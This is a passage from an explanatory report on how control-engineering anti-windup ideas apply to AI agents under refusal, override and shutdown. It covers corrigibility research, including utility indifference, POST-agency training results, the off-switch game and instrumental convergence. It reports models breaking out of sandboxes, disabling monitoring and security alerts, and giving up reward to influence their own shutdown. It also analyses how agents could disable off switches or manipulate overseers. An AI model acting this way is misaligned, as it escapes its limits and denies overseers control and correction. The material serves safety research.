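| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.8 → 1.3 | 3 → 10 | 75.9% → 71.2% |

About half of the fall in blocked calls came from fewer attempts at each denied action. The rest came from fewer different actions being denied, 526 instead of 620. Agents may have applied what they learned from one refusal to later actions, though the runs also differed by chance. The smallest model repeated itself just as often with feedback as without, perhaps because it could not use the explanation.

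Qwen3.8-27B completed fewer tasks with feedback, although it repeated itself less and recovered more often. The feedback probably did not cause the drop. In 35 of the 43 tasks that the model completed with bare denials but not with feedback, the run with feedback had no denials, so the model received no feedback. Both the drop and the overall rise in completed tasks, from 68.9% to 70.9%, could be due to chance.

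These results show that explanations reduce repetition, but they don't show that repeated refusals had built up pressure. An agent that is refused without an explanation may reasonably suspect a fault and try again. That suspicion would sometimes be correct, since 72 of the 1,702 stopped calls came from a fault in how LEANGUARD handled prices.

Another part of LEANGUARD is closer to literal back-calculation. It searches for a similar call that it can prove the policy allows. If an account has spent 60 of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70, the program can offer 40, if the task allows a smaller amount. The computed output is then 70, the applied output 40 and the gap −30. The program found a permitted alternative for 88 of the 252 denials caused by the details of a call, typically in 2 milliseconds. It did this after the runs had ended, so the effect on an agent is unknown.

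### Refusals as binding limits

Back-calculation subtracts the excess automatically, but an agent's response to a refusal that comes with an explanation depends on its policy. The refusal works as feedback only if the agent treats it as binding. OpenAI's long-running model instead used information about a block to plan its next attempt, which resembles a correction with its sign reversed.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires an agent to work within a scope agreed with the user. The scope covers the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause and the points at which it must pause. If the agent can't finish the task within that scope, it should notify the user and seek approval. It may not exceed the scope even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. The document also prohibits agents from adopting evading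 shutdown as a goal.

OpenAI has since reorganized the document around five values, one of which is faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, October 2026). OpenAI now asks models to use judgement where their instructions don't address a situation, while remaining faithful to human oversight. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

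Anthropic's equivalent is less specific about obstacles but firm about stop orders. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, ask Claude not to undermine people with the proper authority when they act as a check on AI, for example by telling it to stop an action, even if Claude is confident in its own reasoning. This doesn't mean obeying every user or obeying Anthropic blindly.

Both companies use these documents in training but acknowledge that their models do not always behave as described. Anthropic therefore combines the two remedies in auto mode. With each denial, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to respect the boundary and look for a safer approach. If its actions keep being denied, the cap stops it.

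### An agent without access to a folder

Suppose a user asks an agent to write a sales report and save it in a shared folder. The agent is allowed to write only in its own project folder, so the harness blocks the save. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's classifier similarly blocks writes to a team's cloud storage until someone adds that destination to the settings.

Without a retry limit or an informative refusal, the agent receives only the message "write failed". It can't tell a refusal from a fault, so it tries again. With a limit of three attempts, it stops after the third refusal, and the user has to find out what went wrong.

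An informative refusal could read: "This run may write only in the project folder. The owner of the shared folder can grant access." An agent that accepts the refusal saves the report in the project folder, tells the user where it is and asks whether the owner will grant access. With both remedies in place, the agent has the same chance to respond well, and the harness stops it if it doesn't.

To see how a retry cap and an explained refusal combine, suppose that an agent repeats a refused write with probability r, where r is 90% without an explanation and 30% with one. The agent makes 1/(1 − r) attempts on average without a cap, and 1 + r + r² with a cap of three attempts. The chance of reaching the cap is r².

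| Remedy | Average attempts | Most attempts possible | Runs that reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | No limit | No cap |
| Cap of three | 2.7 | 3 | 81% |
| Informative refusal | 1.4 | No limit | No cap |
| Both | 1.4 | 3 | 9% |

The explanation helps mainly by saving the user's attention, since the cap interrupts 9% of runs instead of 81%. If the agent ignores explanations, r stays at 90%. The informative refusal then has no effect on its own, and about one run in eight makes more than 20 attempts. Combining it with the cap gives the same results as the cap alone.

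In this example r stays the same after every refusal, so the agent is persistent but has not wound up. If r rose with each refusal, the averages without a cap would be higher, but the limit of three would still hold.

### Keeping a stop order in force

Suppose the user now tells the agent to leave the shared folder alone. If the harness later shortens the transcript and drops that message, the agent may try the folder again. In the OpenClaw incident, the harness probably dropped the rule about waiting for approval in this way. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT also shortens long conversations, and that users may not know which parts the model can still read. Losing an instruction is not strictly windup, and neither a cap on retries nor a better explanation of the refusal fixes it.

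The harness can keep the order outside the transcript, check it before every action, and add it back to the transcript after each shortening. The check enforces the order, and the reminder lets the agent plan work it is still allowed to do. The harness should store the count of refusals with the order, because otherwise each shortening could give the agent three new attempts.

LEANGUARD already keeps its history outside the model, and its policy language could express a stop order, although Sankar and colleagues did not test one. The language includes the operator SINCE. The formula "p SINCE q" is true if q happened at some earlier point and p has held ever since. A policy could allow writes to the folder only if

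- (no stop order) SINCE (a person authorised the writes)

A stop order makes this false until a person authorises the writes again. The agent cannot change the result by writing anything in its transcript.

Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, builds a simpler version, a stop flag that the program checks before each step and the agent can't change. In the sample code, the agent keeps running if the flag is missing. It is safer to halt when the stop flag is missing, as LEANGUARD does when evidence is missing, though a storage fault will then also stop legitimate work.

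The order also has to reach any other agents helping with the task. OpenAI's 2025 rules require an agent that delegates work to make sure its helpers respect later changes, including requests to stop. The rules also recommend recording the agreed scope in a structured form that the platform can check, and they require a time limit after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope.

An agent can keep applying a lasting order after it has served its purpose, as when one of OpenAI's agents applied an instruction meant for a search to a later repair. The record should therefore state which actions the order covers and who can lift it. An order about the shared folder would then not stop the agent from finishing the report in its own folder.

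## Handover without a motive to resist

A stop flag outside the agent works only while the agent can't disable it, and an agent that expects to achieve more by continuing has a reason to try. Bumpless handover prevents a jolt when control changes hands, but it was not designed for this problem. Utility indifference, a closely related calculation, adjusts an agent's goal so that the agent expects the same value whether or not someone overrides it.

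### The shutdown problem

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with the example of an AI rigged with explosives that people can detonate if it turns against them. The explosives offer little protection if the AI first takes control of the detonator or the person holding it. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it would gain nothing by taking control of either.

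Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned this into a design problem with a shutdown button. They looked for a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome and that the agent tries to maximise on average, with five properties:

- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no reason to prevent the press.
- It has no reason to cause the press.
- Any agents it builds, and any later versions of itself, also obey shutdown commands.
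- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In this model the agent acts once, a person presses the shutdown button or doesn't, and the agent acts again. The simplest design uses the normal goal, UN, if nobody presses the button and a shutdown goal, US, if somebody does. Suppose the agent expects to score 10 under UN by carrying on and 2 under US by shutting down, the chance of a press is 50%, and disabling the button lowers the score by 1. Leaving the button alone gives an expected score of 6 and disabling it gives 9, so the agent disables it.

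Raising the value of shutdown to 20 reverses the problem, because the agent now does best by getting someone to press the button. Soares and colleagues warn that it might deliberately do harm to make that happen. A value of 10 would be right at first, but the value the agent expects from continuing changes as it works. If that rises to 30, the agent has a reason to prevent shutdown, and if it falls to 4, the agent has a reason to cause it.

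Researchers disagree about how often real agents would have such a motive. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that a request to stop is evidence that continuing would turn out badly. The paper concludes that the usual arguments need further assumptions to show that agents would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. It doesn't show that they would comply, so a design that removes the motive could still be useful.

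### An offset equal to the difference

Utility indifference recalculates the value of shutdown as the agent's prospects change:

- U = UN if nobody presses the button
- U = US + f if somebody presses it
- f = E(UN if no press) − E(US if press)

E stands for the agent's expected value, given the action it has just taken. In the example, the offset f is 10 − 2 = 8, so a press is worth 2 + 8 = 10, the same as carrying on. Leaving the button alone is now worth 10 whatever the chance of a press, while disabling it is still worth 9. If the expected value of carrying on rises to 30, f rises to 28.

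After a press, the offset adds 8 to the value of every action still open to the agent, so it doesn't change which action is best, and the agent shuts down as US requires. Before the press, the agent acts exactly like one that has only the normal goal and believes nobody will press the button. Soares and colleagues prove both results for their model.

The method also applies to other overrides. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the method's aim in terms of a switch between any two goals, which would cover a person changing an agent's task.

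The offset also has to cover the agent's earlier choices. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive offset that gives the agent, on shutdown, the reward it would otherwise have expected from that point on. The agent is then indifferent to shutdown once it has reached the button, but it may still have a reason to take a route that avoids the button.

### Matching outputs and matching values

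Both methods take the quantity to be preserved and subtract what the new arrangement would supply by itself. In the earlier handover example, that meant subtracting the controller's proportional term from the person's output.

| | Bumpless handover | Utility indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Offset in the example | −0.2 − (−0.25) = 0.05 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| What it makes equal | Output just before and just after the switch | Expected value with and without the switch |
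| Where the numbers come from | Measurements | The agent's predictions |
| When it changes behaviour | After the switch | Before the switch |

The most important difference is when each number takes effect. The 0.05 shifts every output, but only once the controller takes over. The 8 affects what the agent does before the button is pressed and changes nothing afterward. An indifferent agent can therefore still stop with a jolt, for example by dropping a load that a crane was lifting. Even a perfectly smooth handover does nothing to discourage an agent from blocking the switch.

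Mistakes are also easier to see in a controller than in an agent. If an engineer gets the integral term wrong, the output visibly jumps at the switch. Suppose a separate program calculates the agent's offset and puts the value of carrying on at 9, when the agent itself expects 10. A press is then worth 9 to the agent, and with a 50% chance of a press it would give up as much as 0.5 in expected value to disable the button. The error stays hidden until the agent can interfere at a smaller loss than that.

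### No reason to maintain the button

Utility indifference does not provide the fourth property. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but this takes some effort.

Suppose the effort costs 0.1. If the machines obey, shutdown is worth 2 under US, and if they keep running it is worth −50.

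| Choice | Carrying on | Shutdown before the offset | Offset | Shutdown after the offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the machines obey | 9.9 | 2 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Skip the work | 10 | −50 | 60 | 10 |

The agent skips the work because the offset fully compensates it for the disaster. Raising the penalty from 50 to 5,000 would only raise the offset. For the same reason, the agent would give up nothing to repair a broken button or to keep its shutdown behaviour when it rewrites its own code.

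Soares and colleagues think this failure is hard to fix because it comes from the balancing. An agent that acts exactly as its normal goal directs until the button is pressed cannot also put effort into what happens afterwards. Bumpless handover avoids the problem only because engineers, not the controller, install and maintain the manual switch.

### Planning as if nobody will press

The other failure comes from calculating the agent's expected value only over cases where nobody presses the button. Suppose the normal goal gives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button would then always mean heads, which raises the expected value without a press to 10. The offset would then give the agent 10 on tails too. The agent therefore builds the arm,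 even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

Similarly, the agent has a reason to remove anything that would lead to a button press after good news, such as people's tendency to shut it down when it obtains something it values highly. An agent that can't reach the button could commit to doing damage after every disappointing result, so that people press the button.

Armstrong's original version is less vulnerable to this trick because it ties the compensation to a random event with a fixed probability, preferably a quantum measurement. An agent may be able to influence a person's decision, but it can't make a quantum measurement depend on a coin. Armstrong also wanted to avoid an event that the agent could come to regard as certain. If a press is certain, the expected value without one is undefined, because calculating it means dividing zero by zero.

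Soares and colleagues suggest that the agent should ask what would happen if nobody pressed the button, instead of what is probably true given that nobody did. Hudson's reward uses this kind of comparison by valuing each choice as if the agent refused every shutdown. On tails, the arm would press the button and the agent would refuse and still get 0, so the arm is worth no more than watching. Hudson also extends the method to agents that create other agents, assuming that the designer knows which actions would create one that resists correction.

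*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) takes the opposite approach by making shutdown the agent's goal, which it earns by doing useful work. An agent that escaped human control would then switch itself off instead of doing harm. This design gives up the third property, since the agent has a reason to manipulate people into pressing the button. The paper treats that danger as less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

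### Preferences that ignore the length of a run

Utility indifference needs an exact offset because the agent can compare any two outcomes. If it values a short run and a long run equally, the slightest improvement to either one makes the agent prefer that run. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents that don't make this comparison. Under "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST), the agent prefers the better of two runs of the same length but has no preference between runs of different lengths, however good or bad they are.

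Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still do so if the mint has chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. These choices are possible, but no set of scores can represent them, because pistachio would need the same score as both kinds of mint, which need different scores from each other.

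Thornley proves that such preferences, together with some other conditions, make an agent act roughly as if it were certain it could not change its chance of being shut down at any given moment. The agent can still prepare for an early shutdown, whereas an agent with utility indifference plans as if it will not be shut down.

One objection is that agents with gaps in their preferences can accept a series of trades in which they pay for something they could have had for free. They might notice this and fill the gaps. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid the loss by making a plan and keeping to it. Some philosophers consider keeping to such a plan irrational, but a designer only needs to be able to train an agent to do it.

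Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) introduced a reward for this training in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. The reward is the agent's score divided by the best possible score for the run length it chose, reduced if the agent has often chosen that length before. The agent gets the most reward by varying the run length and doing as well as it can each time.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried the reward on language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They found that the order of the answer options had partly driven their results, and in October 2026 they reran the experiments with larger models. In one training prompt, the model chooses among four options. It can be shut down after 50,000 steps with an analysis scoring 5 or 3, or after 100,000 steps with an analysis scoring 9 or 7. The reward trains it to choose at random between the 5 and the 9.

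The harder test let the model influence when it was shut down, but doing so lowered its scores. In one prompt, a legal brief would score 3 after an early shutdown and 9 after a late one, with a 65% chance of the early one. The model could cut that chance to 25% by writing a script, but the lost time would lower the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the average score from 5.1 to 5.5 but makes the brief worse whether shutdown comes early or late, so a neutral agent would decline to write it. The updated *Towards shutdownable agents* reports how often each model accepted lower scores to influence the shutdown.

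| Model | Before training | Ordinary reward | New reward | New reward, small gains only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 80.5% | 87.0% | 67.7% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.7% | 98.4% | 93.4% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 81.4% | 86.1% | 66.2% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4% | 94.4% | 75.4% | 71.2% |

The training moved every model in the intended direction. It did more than add randomness, since the models still took the action in at least 95% of cases when it improved their scores. But on the main test, they also gave something up to influence the shutdown in about two-thirds of cases or more. The models only stated a choice between two written options, so the results don't show what an agent with real tools would do.

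The approach may also make agents less useful. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* compares a length-neutral agent to someone who argues that they will be better off not paying their taxes whether or not they go to jail. That person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the agent ignores how its choices affect how long it can work. In the training prompt, choosing the run length at random gives an average score of 7 when 9 was available, and the shortfall grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. Much of the shortfall should disappear if people set the length of the run, since the agent then has no length to choose.

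Length-neutral preferences don't guarantee obedient successors either. A neutral agent will create other agents if doing so helps at every possible length. In a reply published with the updated results, the researchers point out that exact copies would also be neutral, and that the original would give up nothing to hide them from people.

### Ranking obedience above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi ranks shutdown above the task instead of balancing the two. The agent has five scores, for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are so far apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure on a higher-weighted score.

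Suppose the task score ranges from −10 to 10 and has a weight of 1. If irreversible effects carry a penalty of at least half a point, Nayebi's conditions are met by weights of 73 for waiting, 42 for truth, 41 for avoiding such effects, and anything between 42 and 73 for the switch. The waiting score is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone, a difference of 146 after weighting. Even if acting alone scored better on truth, side effects and the task, it would gain at most 84 + 41 + 20 = 145.

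This design rewards the agent for keeping its off switch working, which utility indifference does not. It also requires any agent that the first one creates to inherit the same five scores. The drawback is that the agent must wait for approval before every action. Nayebi's proof that people benefit overall assumes an overseer who always stops an action when they expect it to do more harm than shutting the agent down would. The testers in Anthropic's coding study were far less reliable, missing most of the dangerous commands.

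Nayebi's result for longer tasks is weaker than it first appears. It bounds the chance that the agent ever breaks a rule, allowing for errors in learning the scores and in planning, but the proof requires the gaps between the weights to exceed anything that later rounds could add. With five ranked weights, this is possible only if the agent values a reward one step away at less than a ninth of an immediate one. Such an agent could hardly plan a long task. The bound also grows more than ninefold with each extra round.

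Nayebi also considers agents that an attacker has changed, and proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break the rules. The proof relies on the halting problem, the result that no program can tell for every program whether it will eventually finish. An attacker could make an agent that behaves well while it runs some calculation and disables its off switch if the calculation ends. Predicting whether the agent will ever disable the switch would then require predicting whether the calculation ends.

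The result rules out a universal test, but a developer may still be able to verify a particular agent built to be easy to check. Nayebi also proves that an efficient check exists for a limited number of steps. A harness could require a new check before each further block of steps, although the proof doesn't cover what the agent does after the last checked block.

### Handing the work back to the agent

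Many takeovers end with the person handing the work back. An agent that had no reason to prevent the takeover may then have a reason to undo the person's changes. Suppose an agent is writing a sales report with quarterly figures, and the report scores 10 under the agent's goal. A person takes over, switches to monthly figures, which lowers the score under that goal to 6, and hands the report back. If the agent resumes with its old goal, it gains 4 by restoring the quarterly figures.

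Bumpless handover has the same weakness unless the controller also adopts the current measurement as its new target. An agent can do the equivalent by treating the person's changes as part of its instructions until someone says otherwise.

That rule is wrong when the interruption was not a correction. If a laptop went to sleep halfway through a task, the agent should continue with its old plan, like the pump that works better if it resumes at the output it had before the stop. The harness should record why control changed hands, or ask the person why when they return control.

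Clearing the transcript would remove the old plan along with much that the agent needs, as happened when researchers cleared the simulated drone's memory. The harness could keep the transcript and add a short record of what the agent was about to do, what the person did instead, and which files changed. This record would be much like the extra inputs that helped the drone. The agent could then sort its earlier notes one by one.

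| In the agent's notes | After the handback |
|---|---|
| It has already emailed the sales team for data | Keep, so that it doesn't send the request again |
| It must not write in the shared folder | Keep until someone with authority lifts the order |
| Next step: format the quarterly tables | Discard |
| The totals are correct | Check again, because the figures have changed |
| The user asked for a summary, but the person deleted it | Ask whether to leave it out |

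The agent should ask only when a change conflicts with an instruction and the record doesn't explain it. It should probably put its questions in a short revised plan and wait for approval before continuing, as with a pause after repeated refusals.

Work that was half finished at the takeover needs more care. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent that receives a shutdown signal on a building site should stop its machines at once, which could endanger people nearby, or stay partly active for days to dismantle what it has built. A partly converted database raises a similar problem in software. Before repeating an interrupted step, the agent should check how much of it is done, since both the interrupted run and the person may have completed part of it.

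A developer could test the handback by having a person make a harmless change without explanation. In half the runs, the agent that wrote the original version gets the work back after the change. In the other half, a new agent receives the same files and instructions, with the change already made. If the first group reverses the change more often, the agent's old plan still affects what it does after the handback.

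## Where the comparison breaks for goal-directed systems

The standard remedies for windup rely on facts about controllers that engineers rarely need to state. Written out for AI agents, the argument for the comparison has five premises:

1. The limit on the agent is beyond its reach.
2. The agent's push after an override comes from a stored state that someone can reset.
3. The original target was right, so the agent should go back to pursuing it when the override ends.
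4. Someone measures the gap between what the agent asked for and what happened.
5. Engineers can model the agent well enough to prove that a remedy works.

All five hold for the PI controller in the worked example.

### A limit beyond the agent's reach

A valve's end stop is a piece of metal that no controller output can move. An agent's limits can be almost as firm. The model can only write text, so if the harness runs separately and checks every request, nothing the model writes can change the rules. Munirathinam's harness ended all 120 of its runs in this way.

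But permissions, monitors and sandboxes are mostly software, and many agents are built to work on software. The OpenAI agents that switched off security alerts and removed a program's monitoring did so during a repair and a migration. An agent with enough access can change its own limits, and what it does with that access depends on its reasons.

A goal can give a system a reason to resist correction. Instrumental convergence is the idea that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, help with almost any final goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have such tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteract them. One of his examples was a chess robot that resists being turned off because it can't win games while off.

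*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) applies the idea to human override. Clark considers an agent that treats its goal as settled, meaning it doesn't expect an override to reveal a mistake in the goal or in its own work. If such an agent expects to achieve 100 by finishing a job and nothing after an override, a 5% chance of an override reduces what it expects to achieve by 5, whatever the job is. Clark presents this as an incentive to interfere, not a prediction that the agent will, because the agent may find that it would lose more by interfering than it would gain.

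Giving the agent a benevolent goal doesn't remove the incentive. An agent that wants people to do well has no reason to kill its overseers, but it could still gain by making sure they never use their veto. Suppose it values the welfare of a million people equally, and ten of them hold the veto. Harming those ten reduces the total by at most a hundred-thousandth. Under Clark's assumptions, the agent gains overall if preventing the veto recovers more than that share of its goal. One of those assumptions equates the most the goal could achieve with the population's total welfare, which Clark acknowledges stipulating without evidence.

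Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent need not pursue everything that is useful to it. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. An agent with several goals could likewise leave an off switch alone even if it found the switch inconvenient.

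Thorstad also criticises a well-known theorem by Turner and colleagues, which rests on counting. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or carry on and choose among three others. If the four states have different values and we assign those values in every possible order, shutdown is best in only a quarter of the orders, so the agent would avoid it in the other three-quarters. The theorem extends this reasoning to environments with many steps.

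Thorstad's counterexample replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and there are three others, then by the same count, three-quarters of the agents would choose Dreamland. Either designers could disable most agents by offering them Dreamland, or the number of available states is a poor guide to what agents will do. Thorstad prefers the second conclusion, and adds that shuffling an agent's values reveals little about how it will act on its actual values.

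*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a more limited claim. It proves that power is useful for most randomly chosen goals, but also that an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give. For example, access to a company's email and access to its bank account each let an agent do things the other does not, so the better choice depends on the goal. The result is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they could gain near-absolute power than when they are choosing between two ordinary tools. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Clark cites, finds a bias towards keeping options open but none towards survival.

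These objections weaken the case for a general drive towards power, but they do less to support the premise, which fails as soon as an agent has both the access and a reason to remove a single limit on a single task. OpenAI's long-running model broke out of its sandbox to submit a benchmark result, which didn't require a general drive towards power.

### The off-switch game

An agent that can disable its off switch may still have a reason to leave it alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot can take the action it is considering, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

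Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who knows the action's true value will allow it only when it is good, so waiting for that person's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person never leaves the robot worse off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

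The advantage of waiting depends on whether the person's decision carries information. If a random fault pressed the switch half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act at once. This design gives the robot a reason to keep its switch working, whereas utility indifference makes an agent neutral about its switch.

But if the person chooses wrongly with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10ε. This falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when the person is wrong 40% of the time. If the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should wait as long as the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot would be if it acted.

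| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a reliable person | Human error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by waiting, and loses if the person ever makes a mistake. Clark's agent is in this position because its goal is settled. Clark accepts that an agent uncertain of its goal has the opposite incentive.

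Real overseers may miss bad actions much more often than they stop good ones. In Anthropic's coding study, the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. With the 60% figure, the robot would still benefit from waiting for an overseer this lax if the overseer wrongly stopped fewer than about 9% of good actions. But the robot would gain at most 0.54 by waiting, so even a small loss from the delay could cancel the benefit.

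Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who errs more often when less is at stake. The chance that this person allows an action worth U is

- 1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β at 5, the person wrongly stops an action worth 10 about 12% of the time and one worth 1 about 45% of the time. For some people the right amount of deference is none. An autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

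Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, let the robot learn the person's values from stated preferences, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. They again find that the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's values. This is a problem for any agent that learns, because good answers from the person reduce that uncertainty. In the risotto example, the robot's estimate reproduces the person's preferences after 30 comparisons. The agent's safety therefore depends on it staying uncertain about cases where it could still be wrong.

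### A stored state that someone can reset

Because an agent's weights stay fixed while it works, a developer can in principle list and delete everything the agent has accumulated during a task. The agent that tuned the trapped-ion experiment recovered when it got a fresh transcript, much as a controller recovers when someone resets its sum to zero.

A reset removes only the part of the push that built up earlier. In the worked example, if someone sets the sum to zero while the error is still 1, the proportional term still contributes 0.5 on the next step because the controller hasn't reached its target. A learned goal works similarly. An agent with an empty transcript and a half-finished report has no stored plan to delete, but it can work out again that the report is unfinished and that the shared folder is the obvious place to save it.

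Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. In a world with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Clearing this agent's memory would not remove its preference for keys, which is in the weights. Thorstad doubts that a language model, with its much broader training, would learn such a crude goal. That is plausible, but clearing memory would not remove a subtler learned goal either.

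An agent may also compute its goal as it goes along. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, write the goal as

- ζ(t) = Γ(I(t − τ))

Here ζ is the goal, τ is a delay, and I is the information available to the agent, including its observations, memory, tool results and messages from people. The rule Γ turns that information into a goal. If a person overwrites ζ but leaves I and Γ unchanged, the next update restores the old goal. A harness that puts a stop order back each time the transcript is shortened avoids this by changing I. A language model's Γ is largely in its weights, which only training can change.

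Training is a slower and less certain remedy. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes a generative model as a set of nested processes that run at different speeds, with weight updates the slowest. It points out that small changes to the weights can undo trained behaviour, and that no training procedure can anticipate every situation the model will run in. Overrides during training can also teach some agents to avoid being overridden.

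The premise therefore holds for a mistaken plan in the transcript but not for a goal that the model derives anew. In the test for accumulated pressure, the runs with a cleared transcript would help distinguish the two cases.

### A target that was right all along

When a valve is fully open, the tank's target level may still be correct. Anti-windup design assumes that it is, and is meant to restore normal control quickly.

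The same assumption is often reasonable for robots. As an article on Robohub explains, if a robot's objective is correct, any push on its arm is a disturbance, so the robot should give way for safety and then return to its planned path. An AI agent whose network connection drops for a minute also has no reason to change its goal.

People usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) treats the person's true objective as a hidden quantity and each push as evidence about it. The robot then changes how it does the rest of the task, even after the person lets go. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and O'Malley, 2021) reports that learning from pushes in this way improved both the robot's performance and people's satisfaction.

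Suppose a robot is 80% sure that its route is right. On a right route, a person pushes it by accident 10% of the time, and on a wrong route they push it 70% of the time. After one push, the probability that the route is right is

- 0.8 × 0.1/(0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.36

After a second push it is about 0.08. The robot's stored state builds up with each intervention, but the build-up makes the robot less likely to resume its old route, which is the opposite of windup. A robot that began with complete certainty would learn nothing from any number of pushes.

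Learning from corrections can also fail. Losey and colleagues note that people push imprecisely, so a robot can learn things they didn't mean to teach it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) identifies a harder case, in which the robot can't represent what the person wants. For example, a robot might consider only how high to carry a cup. If a person pushes its arm sideways and slightly down to keep the coffee away from a laptop, the robot concludes that they want the cup lower. Tracking its uncertainty doesn't help, because every explanation the robot considers is wrong.

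Interruptions of AI agents also have mixed causes. In Anthropic's Claude Code sample, some users interrupted to correct the agent, which can be evidence about what its goal should be, while others just wanted to take the next step themselves. An agent should not treat every interruption as a new goal, but it can't assume that its old goal was right either.

A good remedy for windup may do harm if the old goal was wrong. Clamping helped in the worked example because someone had moved the target, and the controller could follow it sooner. If a person had held the actuator back without changing the target, the clamped controller would have headed for the old target as soon as they let go. Similarly, an agent with no accumulated pressure could go straight back to the wrong task. Whether an override is a limit or a command has to be settled first, and correcting the stored state cannot settle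 it.

### A gap that someone measures

This premise can hold exactly for blocked tool calls. If an agent proposes to spend 70 and LEANGUARD offers 40, the harness has both numbers. Engineers don't always have a perfect measurement either, as with the closed isolating valve.

Corrections in words are harder to use because they can be ambiguous. "Leave the folder alone" could mean that the agent should stop writing there, stop reading, or undo what it has already written. Eslami and Yu represent a person's message as the intended signal plus an error for ambiguity, but they set the error to zero and leave ambiguity for future work.

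The most damaging error reverses the correction, though most misunderstandings between people and agents are milder. Suppose a controller with a correction gain of 0.5 receives the gap with the wrong sign a fraction q of the time. Its average gain is then 0.5 × (1 − 2q). At q = 20%, the gain falls to 0.3. On average, the correction has no effect at 50%, and above 50% it pushes the controller further past the limit.

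A verbal correction also takes time, because a person has to notice the problem, decide what to do and type a message, and the harness has to deliver it. An agent that acts every two seconds can take 15 actions in half a minute. In Munirathinam's tests, the agents needed only about 2.5 more commands to finish, so a correction that arrived three commands late would usually have been useless.

Amo Alonso and Pavone consider the loop between a model and the outside world the hardest part of an AI system to govern. A person can observe the agent's actions and add text, but can't directly read or set the state that determines how that text will affect the next action. The article describes a test of whether feedback over five turns could change how formally Gemma 3 4B wrote. The feedback could reliably produce barely half the range of formality, which in control terms means the correction had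 saturated.

Measurements inside the model could provide a numerical gap. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe one method that uses a simple formula to measure a feature, such as negative sentiment, from the activations at each layer. If the reading is 0.9 and the upper limit is 0.6, the method makes the smallest change to the activations that brings the reading down to 0.6. The method changes nothing when the reading is within the limits.

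This correction has a size and a sign, and it doesn't depend on the model interpreting a message. But it helps against windup only if researchers can find a measurement that tracks the pressure to resist an override. The frustration and desperation patterns that Jhaveri and colleagues measured are candidates, though the evidence that these patterns drive misbehaviour is weak.

### A model good enough for proof

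Engineers don't need a complete model of a jet engine to control it safely. As Amo Alonso and Pavone point out, engineers measure a few important quantities and correct them through feedback. Anti-windup proofs also don't require an exact model of the actuator.

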